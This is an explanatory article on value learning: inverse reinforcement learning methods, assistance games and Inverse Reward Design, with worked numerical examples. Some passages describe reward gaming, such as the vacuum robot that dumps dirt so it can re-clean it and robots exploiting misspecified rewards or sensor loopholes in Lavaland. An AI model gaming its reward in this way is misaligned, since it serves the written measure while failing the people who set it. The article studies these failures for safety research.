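# Treating a person's objective as an unknown: reward uncertainty and value learning

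## What does it mean to treat a person's objective as an unknown?

Reward uncertainty is an approach to designing AI systems in which a machine serves a person's objective without knowing at first what that objective is. The designers supply a set of candidate objectives, a starting probability for each, and an assumption about how a person's wants lead to their actions. The machine then observes the person and revises the probabilities. Researchers call this inference *value learning*, and they use *value alignment* for the larger aim of getting machines to pursue what people want. Much of the work comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and his students and colleagues, although economists had worked out much of the mathematics decades earlier.

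In the usual design, which Russell calls the standard model in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, people write down an objective and the machine looks for the actions that can be expected to achieve it. This works well for chess, where a program gets 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and these scores cover the whole point of the game. Few jobs outside games come with such a complete measure of success.

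### A vacuum robot with the wrong reward

The standard example of a bad performance measure comes from a textbook footnote. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1995), Russell and Norvig warned that if you score a cleaning machine by the dirt it cleans up, a clever one will bring in a load of dirt each morning and quickly clean it up. By the third edition (2010), the example had moved into the main text of the chapter *Intelligent Agents*, and the robot no longer brought in dirt from outside. Instead, it cleans the floor, dumps the dirt out and cleans it up again throughout an eight-hour shift.

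A one-room version of this robot illustrates the basic terms. The *states* are a dirty floor and a clean floor. The *actions* available at each step are sucking up dirt, dumping the bag and waiting. Sucking leaves the floor clean, dumping leaves it dirty and waiting changes nothing. In a more complicated world, each action could lead to several possible next states, each with its own probability. A *reward function* R(s, a) gives a number to each action a in each state s. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, so that a point earned t steps from now is worth γ^t points today. Together, these make up a *Markov decision process*, the standard mathematical description of making repeated choices over time. ("Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action.) A *policy* is a rule for what to do in each state, and its *value*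 is the expected discounted sum of its rewards.

Suppose γ is 0.9, the floor starts dirty, and the designer awards one point for each load of dirt the robot picks up. A robot that cleans once and then waits earns 1 point in total. A robot that alternates between sucking and dumping earns 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …, or about 5.3, and no policy does better on the reward as written. But the owner wanted a clean floor, so the true reward is one point for every step that ends with the floor clean. Under that reward, cleaning once and waiting earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10, while alternating earns about 5.3. The gap of about 4.7 is the *regret*, the value the robot loses, measured by the true reward, by acting on a different one.

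Better planning makes this problem worse. A less capable robot that never discovered the dumping trick would have served the owner well. The textbook's remedy is a better measure, with one point for each clean square at each step and perhaps a penalty for electricity and noise. But it is hard to see where the list of penalties should stop, because the owner may also care about the cat, the rug and the baby asleep next door.

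### The same robot with the reward left open

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the reward as R(s, a; θ), where a may include the actions of both person and machine. The *reward parameter* θ picks out one reward function from a family. The person knows θ and the machine does not, but the machine's reward is calculated with the person's θ. Statisticians would call θ a *latent variable*, a quantity that is not measured directly and has to be inferred. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, treats θ as part of the person's hidden internal state and the person's actions as observations of it.

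For the vacuum robot, θ might have two values, one for "dirt picked up" and one for "floor clean". Suppose the owner sweeps the kitchen one evening and then puts the broom away. If she cared about dirt picked up, she would have tipped the dustpan back onto the floor and swept again. So a robot that gives both hypotheses some probability can learn from watching her sweep once that she wants a clean floor, which the designer failed to write down.

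In the formal model, the robot's objective is always to maximise the person's reward, and only its estimate of that reward changes. The robot learns what the person wants without coming to want the same things for itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a person whose behaviour in the morning often shows a desire for coffee. A robot can learn this by watching, "but we don't want the robot to want coffee!" It should want the person to have coffee. A robot that copied the person's reward function into itself might compete with the person for coffee.

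The standard model is a special case of this one. If the designers put all the starting probability on a single value of θ, the machine behaves exactly as if they had written that reward into it. No evidence can then change its belief, because every other value starts with zero probability, and multiplying zero by anything gives zero. For the same reason, the machine can never learn a reward function that the designers left out of the family.

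### Prior, behavioural model, posterior

The inference has three parts. The first is a *prior*, P(θ), the probability of each candidate reward before the machine has seen the person do anything. The second is a *behavioural model*, P(a | s, θ), which gives the probability that a person with reward parameter θ takes action a in state s. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, bundles these two together with the set of candidates under the name "population model", a helpful name because it describes a population of possible people from whom the actual person is one draw. The third part is the *posterior*, the revised probabilities, and Bayes' rule supplies it:

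P(θ | actions) ∝ P(θ) × P(a₁ | s₁, θ) × P(a₂ | s₂, θ) × …

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", so the last step is to rescale the results to add up to 1. A candidate gains probability when the observed actions are more likely under it than under the other candidates.

Of the three parts, the behavioural model matters most, and it cannot be learned from data alone. Hadfield-Menell contrasts a person's goal with ordinary facts about the environment. A machine with unlimited observations can learn how often a floor gets dirty, but it cannot learn a person's goal by watching them unless it also assumes something about how goals produce behaviour. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) makes the same point about every method of this kind. Instead of writing down the right reward, designers must therefore write down a family of rewards that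 contains it, along with a tolerable account of how people act. Much of the disagreement among researchers in this area is about whether this is easier.

The simplest behavioural model has people always choosing the best option. It is also brittle, because a single slip by the person would rule out the true reward for good. Most researchers use a softer version, *Boltzmann rationality*, which borrows its formula from the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann's work on the energies of particles. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built it into the Bayesian scheme:

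P(a | s, θ) ∝ exp(β × Q(s, a; θ))

Here Q(s, a; θ) is the value, under θ, of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they make fewer mistakes, until in the limit they make none.

### Apples and pears

Suppose a machine considers two hypotheses about a person. Under the first, an apple is worth 1 to them and a pear 0. Under the second, these values are swapped. The prior odds are even, and the person chooses one fruit at a time from a full bowl, so no choice affects later ones and Q is just the worth of the fruit.

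With β = 1, an apple-lover takes the apple with probability e/(e + 1), about 73%, and a pear-lover takes it with probability 1/(e + 1), about 27%. The person takes an apple. Since the prior odds were even, the first hypothesis now has a probability of 73%. Each further apple multiplies the odds by e^β, here about 2.7, so after three apples the odds are about 20 to 1 and the probability is 95%. Running the same three choices through other values of β gives quite different answers:

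| Assumed β | Probability of the apple hypothesis after one apple | After three apples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 52% | 57% |
| 1 | 73% | 95% |
| 5 | 99% | over 99.9% |

The person made the same choices in every row, but at β = 0.1 the machine would need to see thirty consecutive apple choices to reach the 95% that it reached after three at β = 1. Assuming the wrong β can make the machine overconfident. If it assumes β = 1 while people choose at β = 0.1, then after three apples it will assign 95% probability to the person preferring apples, although about one pear-lover in nine would have taken three apples too.

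A high β is the more informative assumption, as in the table, when the hypotheses disagree about which option is best, but it can be less informative when they agree. For example, a third hypothesis might be that an apple is worth 1 and a pear 0.9. A flawless chooser would take the apple every time under both this hypothesis and the first, so their choices could never distinguish the two. A noisy chooser at β = 1 would take the pear 48% of the time under the third hypothesis and 27% under the first, so how often they make this mistake is evidence of how much they prefer apples.

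Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found this effect in a simulated navigation task. For the first half of each run, a simulated person steered a robot around a grid, choosing a route that would teach it where the rewards lay. The robot then continued alone from a random position. Its regret was lowest when it assumed the person was moderately rational. When it assumed the person acted at random, it learned nothing, and when it assumed the person was almost perfectly rational, too many different rewards predicted the same best route. The simulated person was a program that knew how the robot learned, so the result is weak evidence about which assumption would work best with real people.

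Uncertainty about a person's objective makes a practical difference only when the machine may still get more evidence, because then it can have reason to wait, watch or ask. Suppose a person is equally likely to want an apple or a pear, and the right fruit is worth one point. Each fruit is then worth half a point on average, and a machine with no prospect of learning more could treat those averages as a fixed reward and lose nothing. Russell concedes this in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*.

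### Where the idea came from

The worry about giving machines the wrong objective is much older than the method of treating the objective as unknown. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) warned that anyone who uses a machine that works too fast for people to step in must first make sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really ...". Besides the sorcerer's apprentice, he gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which bankrupts its owner with unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener did not offer a procedure for getting the purpose right.

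Economists, meanwhile, were inferring what people want from their choices for their own reasons. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed studying consumers through the preferences that their purchases reveal. Daniel McFadden in 1973 and John Rust in 1987 turned choices into statistical estimates of what people want, McFadden for single decisions and Rust for decisions that unfold over time. Economists use this approach, called *structural econometrics*, because estimated preferences can predict behaviour in conditions nobody has yet observed. Denmark, for example, has long taxed new cars so heavily, and with so little variation, that past data alone could not show what a tax cut would do. Economists there estimated what car owners want and used the estimates to compute how they would respond to other tax rates. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) traces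 how economics and machine learning separately arrived at much the same mathematics. For example, the model that economists call a multinomial logit is known in computer science as Boltzmann rationality.

In computing, this work began with a three-page abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (Russell, 1998). Reinforcement learning trains a machine to maximise a given reward, and Russell asked how to do the reverse and infer the reward from behaviour. One motive was scientific, since the reward functions of animals and people can't be observed directly. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) gave the first algorithms for this problem, known as *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), and immediately faced the difficulty that a large set of reward functions fits any one policy.

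In this form of IRL, the subject acts without regard to the observer. In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the two partners in what researchers now call an *assistance game*, where the person and the machine share one reward but only the person knows it. Their paper opens with Wiener's warning and closes by replying that the best course is to put no specific purpose into the machine and to design machines that "provably converge to the right purpose as they go along". This was more an ambition than a result, because the paper's theorems assume that both players know the correct prior over θ, and nobody has such a prior for a real person.

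Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) presented the programme to a general audience as three principles: the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as it can, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and what it learns about them comes ultimately from human behaviour. An earlier version, in slides for a conference talk (Russell, 2017), referred to human "values" and called behaviour the "best" source of information about them. The principles resemble Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, but *You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead*, an introduction to the book's ideas, explains that they are guidance for the people who build the machine, not rules for it to obey.

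Russell argues for the first principle by saying that a definition of intelligence was carried over from people to machines without anyone checking that it fit. Calling people intelligent for achieving their own objectives makes sense, because people are entitled to have them. A machine has no such entitlement, so it should pursue ours. The second principle follows almost directly, since we cannot state our objectives completely. In an interview, *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, he called it less a principle than "a statement of fact", and credited it with the safety benefits he expects, including a machine that lets people switch it off. He also finds it odd that AI researchers stopped assuming certain knowledge of the world in the 1980s but for the most part kept assuming certain knowledge of the goal. The 1995 edition of his own textbook, *Artificial Intelligence*,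 mentioned the danger only in a footnote about dirt, while the introduction to the fourth edition (2020) describes the standard model as "probably not the right model in the long run".

The third principle is the hardest to put into practice. Inferring a person's preferences from their behaviour requires a model of how the two are related, and the principles do not specify one.

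## How is a reward function inferred from what people do?

Methods of inverse reinforcement learning differ mainly in what they assume about how people choose. Suppose a commuter can take a toll motorway, which costs £3 and gets her to work in 20 minutes, or back roads, which are free and take 30. Her reward for a trip is minus the sum of its length in minutes and θ times the toll in pounds. The unknown θ is the number of extra minutes she would travel to save a pound.

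### If people always choose the best option

If the commuter takes the back roads every morning and never makes a mistake, then 30 ≤ 20 + 3θ, so θ is at least 3⅓. All higher values fit her choices equally well.

In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell found the same kind of inequality for any Markov decision process. Let R be the list of rewards, one for each state, and P the table of probabilities of moving between states under the person's policy. The value of a state is its reward plus the discounted value of whatever follows, so V = R + γPV, which rearranges to V = (I − γP)⁻¹R. (I is the identity matrix, which plays the part of the number 1.) The policy is optimal exactly when no other action would lead, on average, to more valuable states. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives this condition, which for each alternative action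 a comes to

(P − Pₐ)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0

where Pₐ holds the probabilities of moving between states under action a. These conditions are linear in R, so standard software can handle a great many of them at once. But they are weak. A reward of zero in every state always satisfies them, since someone who cares about nothing can't do better by acting differently.

To break the tie, Ng and Russell chose the reward function under which the person's actions beat the next-best alternatives by the widest total margin. They also capped the size of each reward and added a penalty that pushes most rewards to zero. This *max-margin* method returns a single best guess. The commuter would take the back roads at any θ above 3⅓, but the margin in favour of that route, 3θ − 10 minutes, keeps growing with θ, so the method's answer depends on how the designers set the cap and the penalty.

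The assumption that people choose perfectly is as brittle here as elsewhere. A single trip on the motorway would mean that both routes were optimal, which is possible only if θ is exactly 3⅓. Rawat and Rust report a similar objection from the computer scientist Brian Ziebart, that margin methods require a demonstration to be clearly better than the alternatives, when real demonstrations are noisy and people care about things missing from the observer's list of features.

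### Allowing for mistakes

Boltzmann rationality, which Ramachandran and Amir used for Bayesian IRL, lets her vary her route. Suppose the commuter takes the motorway on three mornings out of ten, and that β is 0.1 per minute, which means that she notices a ten-minute difference but does not always act on it. Her chance of taking the motorway on any morning is then 1/(1 + exp(0.1 × (3θ − 10))). Starting with equal probabilities on four values of θ, Bayes' rule gives:

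| θ (minutes per pound) | Chance of taking the motorway each morning | Posterior probability after ten mornings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 6% |
| 4 | 45% | 25% |
| 6 | 31% | 39% |
| 8 | 20% | 29% |

Bayesian IRL gives the machine this whole distribution, in which 6 is the most probable value but 4 and 8 are still possible. Realistic problems have far too many reward functions to list in a table, so Ramachandran and Amir used a random walk (*Markov chain Monte Carlo*) that visits reward functions in proportion to their posterior probability. This is slow because the computer has to work out the best policy afresh for each reward function it tries.

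They also showed that the max-margin answer is the peak of the posterior when the prior favors reward functions that are mostly zero. So a designer who picks the widest margin has in effect chosen that prior and discarded everything in the posterior except its highest point.

### Maximum entropy

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, started from a different question. Suppose all we know about some drivers is the average of certain features of their trips, such as minutes, tolls and sharp turns. Many probability distributions over routes have those averages. Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with the highest *entropy*, which is the most spread out and so adds the least beyond what the averages require. When the roads themselves involve no chance, this distribution has a simple form:

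P(route) ∝ exp(θ · f(route))

Here f(route) lists the route's features, and θ gives each feature a weight. The weights are multipliers that make the averages match, but they also work as a reward function, since routes with a higher weighted total of features are more likely.

The algorithm finds the weights by maximising the *likelihood*, the probability the model gives to the observed trips. The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to each weight is the observed average of the corresponding feature minus the average the model predicts. The algorithm starts with a guess at θ, works backwards from the destination to find how good each road is, works forwards to find how often a driver would use it, and then adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. It repeats this process until the predicted averages match the observed ones.

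With the commuter's weight on time held at 0.1 per minute, a first guess of θ = 0 predicts that she takes the motorway on 73% of mornings and pays an average toll of £2.19. She actually pays £0.90 on average. The algorithm therefore raises θ, making tolls count for more, until the predicted average matches what she pays, at θ ≈ 6.2 minutes per pound. This is a single best guess, and it depends on the assumed weight on time. With a weight of 0.2 per minute, the same ten mornings give 4.7 minutes per pound.

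A machine with the wrong weights can still serve someone well if it matches the averages of that person's features. Pieter Abbeel and Ng pointed out in 2004 that if the true reward is a weighted sum of the features, any two policies with the same expected features earn the same reward, whatever the weights. A robot that matches the commuter's averages therefore does exactly as well by her standards as she does. But it needs the right θ when roads or prices change.

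Bayesian and maximum-entropy IRL assign the same probabilities to a single choice between two routes, but they can differ over a series of choices. Suppose a left turn leads to one road, a right turn leads to a fork with two more, and all three routes are equally good. Under the maximum-entropy model, a driver takes each route a third of the time. Under Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian model, the driver compares the best route on the left with the best on the right, finds them equal, and so turns left half the time. Which model is more realistic probably depends on whether the two roads on the right are real alternatives or nearly the same road.

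Ziebart and colleagues compared the methods on the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The best route under the maximum-entropy weights shared 79% of its length with the driver's actual route on average, against about 78% for Bayesian IRL, 75% for max-margin and 72% for a simple estimate of travel time. The maximum-entropy model also did best at predicting nearly the whole route, but it matched at least 90% of the route on only 53% of trips.

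When actions have uncertain results, the 2008 version makes the modelled person too willing to gamble, because its entropy includes randomness in the world as well as in the person's choices. Ziebart corrected this in 2010 by counting only the randomness in the choices.

### What economists had already worked out

Rust's 1987 version of these formulas came from a study of when a bus company's maintenance manager replaced engines. In his model, known as *dynamic discrete choice*, the person makes no mistakes and always picks the option with the highest total reward. That total is a reward r(s, a) that the economist can describe, plus a random amount that only the person can see. The commuter might have an early meeting, for example, or have heard about roadworks. Her choices therefore look random to someone who can't see these amounts.

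If these amounts are independent and follow a *Gumbel distribution*, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side, then averaging over them gives

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/σ)

where the sum runs over all the available actions a′, and σ measures the spread of the unseen amounts. This is Boltzmann rationality with β = 1/σ. Q is slightly different from the quantity in Bayesian IRL, however, because here it allows for the unseen amounts still to come. The value of reaching a state is σ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/σ), which is more than the value of the best single option, because the person will be able to pick whichever option turns out to suit her that day. At the fork in the earlier example, with σ = 1, having two equally good roads on the right is worth log 2 more than having one. The driver therefore turns right two-thirds of the time, just as in the maximum-entropy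 model.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that, under suitable choices of scale, Rust's model and the corrected maximum-entropy model have the same values and the same policy for any given reward, so we could not tell them apart from any record of what people did. Rust's model assumes that people optimise perfectly using information the observer lacks, while the maximum-entropy model assumes that they choose partly at random, as if variety itself had value. Bayesian IRL treats the apparent randomness as error.

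An assistant that assumes the wrong explanation for the commuter's choices can predict them perfectly and still give her bad advice. If her three motorway trips were slips, a helpful navigation system would send her down the back roads every day. But if she took the motorway because she had early meetings, the back roads would make her late on those mornings.

The two fields also fit their models in much the same way. Rust's procedure has an outer loop that adjusts θ to raise the likelihood and an inner loop that works out the best policy for each θ. Economists have paid more attention to how far off the estimate could be. Classical dynamic discrete choice provides confidence intervals, but they are valid only if the reward follows the economist's chosen formula. Flexible IRL methods don't assume such a formula, but they generally don't provide valid intervals. *Efficient Inference for Inverse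 Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) shows how to get valid intervals for quantities such as the value of a different policy while using machine learning to estimate behaviour. These intervals are valid only if people choose by the softmax formula above.

### Learning from other kinds of behaviour

Watching someone do a task is only one way to learn what they want. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that many other kinds of evidence fit the same calculation. A machine needs to know which options the person was choosing among, and what each option would mean for its own behaviour. It can then apply Boltzmann rationality to the options, giving option c a probability proportional to

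exp(β × r(c))

where r(c) is the reward of the behaviour that c stands for. If an option could stand for several behaviours, r(c) is their average reward.

| Evidence | Options the person had | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two behaviours on show | That behaviour |
| Demonstration | Every behaviour they could have shown | That behaviour |
| A push on the robot's arm | Every push they could have given | The robot's planned path, bent smoothly to fit the push |
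| Switching the robot off | Switching it off or doing nothing | Stopping on the spot, or carrying on |
| An instruction | Every instruction they could have given | Any behaviour that fits the instruction |
| Praise or a telling-off | Either one | What the robot did (praise), or what the person expected of it (telling-off) |
| The state of a room | Every state it could be in | Any past human behaviour that would have led to that state |

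Comparisons are the simplest case. With two options, the formula becomes

P(first preferred to second) = exp(β r₁) / (exp(β r₁) + exp(β r₂))

This is the *Bradley–Terry* formula, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things by comparing them in pairs. It depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If the difference is zero, the person is equally likely to prefer either option, and if β times the difference is 2, the person prefers the better option 88% of the time. AI developers have used it to train language models on people's comparisons of answers.

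The state of a room can also be evidence of what people want. In an example from Rohin Shah and colleagues, a robot arrives in a house where people can reach a door either along a paved path or across a carpet, and it finds the carpet spotless. Suppose people have crossed the room ten times. If they didn't care about the carpet and took each way half the time, the chance that it would still be spotless is about 1 in 1,000. If they disliked walking on it and did so only 5% of the time, the chance is about 60%. The clean carpet therefore favours the second hypothesis by about 600 to 1, even though the robot never saw anyone cross the room. But the robot needs a fair idea of how many times people have crossed. If nobody has been in the room since the carpet was laid, its condition is not evidence of their preferences.

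Considering the other options also helps a robot interpret instructions. A robot told "Do not go into the water" could comply by never moving. But someone who wanted that could have told it to stay still, so the instruction they gave is evidence that they want it to go somewhere.

The machine combines several pieces of evidence by multiplying their likelihoods, provided that each piece depends only on the reward and not on the others. Jeon and colleagues also had a simulated robot choose which kind of evidence to ask for next. The robot learned most from demonstrations at the start, when it knew little, and comparisons became more useful later for settling details.

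The weak point is the list of options, which the machine usually has to guess. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can make the inference worse, and that a machine with a bad enough model of people could infer a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand.

### When the evidence is a reward someone wrote down

Even a reward function written by the machine's own designer can serve as evidence in this way. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) note that designers write and test rewards with particular settings in mind. In their example, a designer named Alice builds a robot to reach a target across grass and dirt. She writes a reward that favours dirt over grass, and it works well wherever she tries it. The robot then meets lava, which she never considered, and may drive straight into it if it follows her reward literally.

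They model Alice as someone who tends to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the training setting. Let θ be the weights she really cares about and w the weights she writes. Let φ(w) be the average features of the robot's behaviour when it uses w in training, such as how many squares of grass it crosses. Then

P(w | θ) = exp(β × θ · φ(w)) / Z(θ)

The numerator is larger when w leads to behaviour that Alice would like. Z(θ) sums the numerator over every reward she could have written. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior over what she wants.

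There was no lava in training, so the lava entry in φ(w) is zero for every possible w. Any weight Alice gives lava in θ is multiplied by zero and disappears from both the numerator and Z(θ). The robot therefore learns a good deal about grass and dirt from her written reward but nothing about lava, and its posterior for the lava weight is the same as its prior.

Z(θ) is hard to calculate because the robot must work out how it would have behaved under each possible reward in the sum. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two shortcuts. One takes the sum over only a random sample of possible rewards. The other runs maximum-entropy IRL as if the robot had seen β demonstrations of its own training behaviour, so a better designer, who has a higher β, is treated as providing more demonstrations.

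The method also assumes a lot. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up paper, states that the robot has to know the set of rewards the designer chose from and how a machine would behave under each of them.

#### Planning for the worst

Uncertainty about lava doesn't by itself keep the robot out of it, because a robot that maximises expected reward acts on the average of its beliefs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sample reward functions from the posterior and pick the path whose worst reward across the sample is highest.

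Suppose the target is worth 20 points and each step subtracts 1. The short path takes five steps and crosses one square of lava, while the long path takes nine steps and avoids it. The robot has three candidate weights for lava, −10, 0 and +10, so the short path is worth 5, 15 or 25 points. The long path is worth 11 in every case. The short path has the higher average, 15 points, but it could be worth only 5, so the cautious robot takes the long path.

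This rule has two versions. In one, the robot judges a whole path by the sampled reward function that scores it lowest. In the other, it uses the lowest-scoring function at each step, even if no single function scores that low at every step. The step-by-step version is more pessimistic, but it worked better with a limited sample of reward functions. The whole-path version needs one sampled function that gives a low reward to every dangerous kind of ground, whereas the step-by-step version only needs one such function for each kind.

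Both versions also need a zero point. Shifting all the features by the same amount doesn't change which path is best under a single reward function, but it can change which path has the best worst case. If the designers happen to set all of one action's features to zero, that action is worth zero under every reward function, and the robot will choose it unless the alternative is better under all of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several zero points. The average behaviour in training worked best, probably because their test maps looked much like the training maps. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes another cautious rule, which favours actions whose reward varies little across the posterior.

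#### The lava experiment

The researchers tested this in a simulated grid they called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test map was 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They compared their robot with one that took the written reward literally, and counted how often each touched lava.

In the two easier versions, the robot's sensors could identify terrain directly. In one, as in Alice's story, the reward did not account for lava. The other tested whether the robot would exploit a loophole. The robot had two sets of sensors that always agreed in training, but in the test one set identified lava as the target and the other identified it as grass. Training had not shown which set mattered, so the cautious robot headed for the target that both sets identified.

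The harder versions described each square with 50 numbers, drawn from a different distribution for each terrain, and had no feature for lava. The designer's reward was +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. To give the robot this reward, the researchers either fitted a formula that predicted it from the raw numbers, using 1,000 examples of familiar terrain, or trained a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target and attached the reward to the labels.

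The cautious robot touched lava less often than the literal one in all these settings. It reliably avoided lava in the easy settings and did about as well with the raw numbers. The classifier made the task much harder for both robots because it had to assign each lava square to a familiar category, and it sometimes classified one as the target.

This is good evidence that the inference works when its assumptions hold. But Alice was a program, not a human designer, and in the easier versions her reward was picked at random. The method also assumes that designers make independent, random errors, but real designers may share blind spots. And the cautious robot avoids everything unfamiliar, including things its owner would love. If the strange square in the example above had been gold worth 10 points, the robot would have given up 14 points by walking around it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues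 acknowledge this and suggest that the robot go back and ask the designer.

### Route preferences at the scale of Google Maps

The largest published application of IRL is *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* by Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023). They treated each stretch of road as a state and each turn as an action, and learned reward functions from 110 million trips recorded over two weeks. Their largest reward function has 360 million parameters, nearly all of them separate adjustments for individual stretches of road. The rest belong to a neural network that uses features such as travel time, distance and road type.

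Google's existing method took the estimated travel time and added hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. The learned reward raised the share of car routes that exactly matched the driver's from 42.8% to 49.6% worldwide, a relative gain of about 16%. For mopeds and scooters the gain was 24%, but only in a set of nine test cities. In those same cities Barnes and colleagues also compared the main IRL methods on car trips:

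| Method | Exact matches with a simple linear reward | With a neural network and a parameter for each stretch of road |
|---|---|---|
| Max-margin | 42.4% | 46.8% |
| Bayesian (best guess only) | 45.2% | 49.9% |
| Maximum entropy | 45.2% | 50.1% |
| Mixed model | 45.5% | 50.3% |

In the mixed model, drivers consider all the possible routes over the next few stretches of road (ten in the best-performing version) and assume they will take the single best route after that. This model beat the others by only 0.2 percentage points, while a richer reward function improved every method by four or five points. The choice between Bayesian and maximum-entropy assumptions therefore hardly mattered for prediction here.

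It is less clear that the 360 million numbers describe what drivers want. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate is never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, and the model learned a large positive reward for it. The reward improved the directions by making up for the map's error, but it doesn't show that drivers particularly like that road. The trips also came from people who were using the app to navigate, so some of the matches may reflect drivers following its directions. Barnes and colleagues accept that their model will inevitably learn some rewards that are not true preferences.

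They measured success by whether the model's route matched the driver's, and did not ask drivers whether they would have preferred another route. If a driver always takes the same slow road out of habit, her choice counts as evidence that she likes it. The method also returns a single reward for each stretch of road, with no indication of how uncertain that estimate is. This may do little harm in a navigation app, since drivers can ignore its advice, but a machine that acts on its own would need a way to identify which estimates to check.

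## How should a machine act while it does not know the objective?

The choice between an apple and a pear showed that a machine with no prospect of learning more can act on averages and lose nothing. The same holds for whole policies. The value the machine expects from a policy is an average, under its posterior P(θ), of that policy's discounted rewards. Since no action can change P(θ), the machine can do the averaging first, at each step:

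Σ P(θ) E[Σ γ^t R(sₜ, aₜ; θ)] = E[Σ γ^t R̄(sₜ, aₜ)], where R̄(s, a) = Σ P(θ) R(s, a; θ)

R̄, the reward averaged over the machine's beliefs about θ, is an ordinary reward function, so the machine should maximise it as if it were the known objective. If the reward is linear in θ, R̄ is the reward at the mean θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived this by extending a result of Ramachandran and Amir. Maximising an average does not in itself make a machine cautious, which is why the robot in Lavaland needed its worst-case rule.

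The argument breaks down as soon as more evidence may arrive, because P(θ) then depends on what the machine and the person do.

### The assistance game

The assistance game describes this situation formally. It consists of:

- a set of states S
- a set of actions for the person, Aᴴ, and another for the machine, Aᴿ
- the probabilities of moving to each next state, T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ)
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters, and a reward function R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)
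- a probability distribution P₀ over the starting state and θ, which both players know
- a discount factor γ

The game starts with a state and a θ drawn from P₀, and only the person sees θ. At each step both players see the state, act, and see what the other did. Both then receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ). Both players' policies can depend on the states and actions seen so far, but only the person's can also depend on θ. An optimal pair of policies maximizes the expected total reward.

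The definition includes no separate reward for teaching or learning. The person has a reason to teach, and the machine to learn, only because both get more reward when the machine is better informed. An earlier model by Alan Fern and colleagues, the hidden-goal Markov decision process, also had a machine helping someone whose goal it could not observe. But it treated the person as part of the environment, so she had no reason to change her behaviour to help the machine.

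Games in which two partners hold different information are usually very hard to solve, because each has to keep track of what the other may have seen. In the worst case, computing time grows doubly exponentially. The assistance game is easier because the only private information is θ, which the person learns once, at the start.

The machine and the person can be treated as following a single decision-maker, a coordinator who sees everything except θ. At each step the coordinator gives the machine an action and gives the person a table listing one action for each possible θ. The person knows θ and takes the action listed for it. The coordinator sees her action and lowers the probability of every θ for which the table listed a different one. Because the coordinator makes every decision without seeing θ, the problem is a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. Each hidden state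 combines a state of the world with a value of θ, so there are |S| × |Θ| of them.

It follows that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the machine's belief about θ, so the machine does not need to store the history that led to that belief.

The reduced problem is still large. With five possible actions and ten values of θ, the coordinator must choose among 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, tables at every step. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this exponential growth by using the fact that the person is fully informed, though larger games need further approximations.

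### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the game with a person and a robot making office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and every θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The person first makes two staples, one of each item, or two paperclips. The robot then makes 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips, and the game ends.

Before she acts, the mean θ is ½. Ninety of either item would be worth 45 points on average, and 50 of each would be worth exactly 50, so the robot would hedge. Now suppose the robot expects her to make two staples if θ is below ⅓, two paperclips if it is above ⅔, and one of each in between. She makes two staples. The robot's posterior is now uniform between 0 and ⅓, with a mean of 1/6. It has no further chance to learn, so it should act as if θ were exactly 1/6:

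| The robot makes | Expected value at θ = 1/6 |
|---|---|
| 90 staples | 75 |
| 50 of each | 50 |
| 90 paperclips | 15 |

The robot makes 90 staples. Averaged over all possible values of θ, seeing her one move raises the value of the robot's work from 50 points to about 67.

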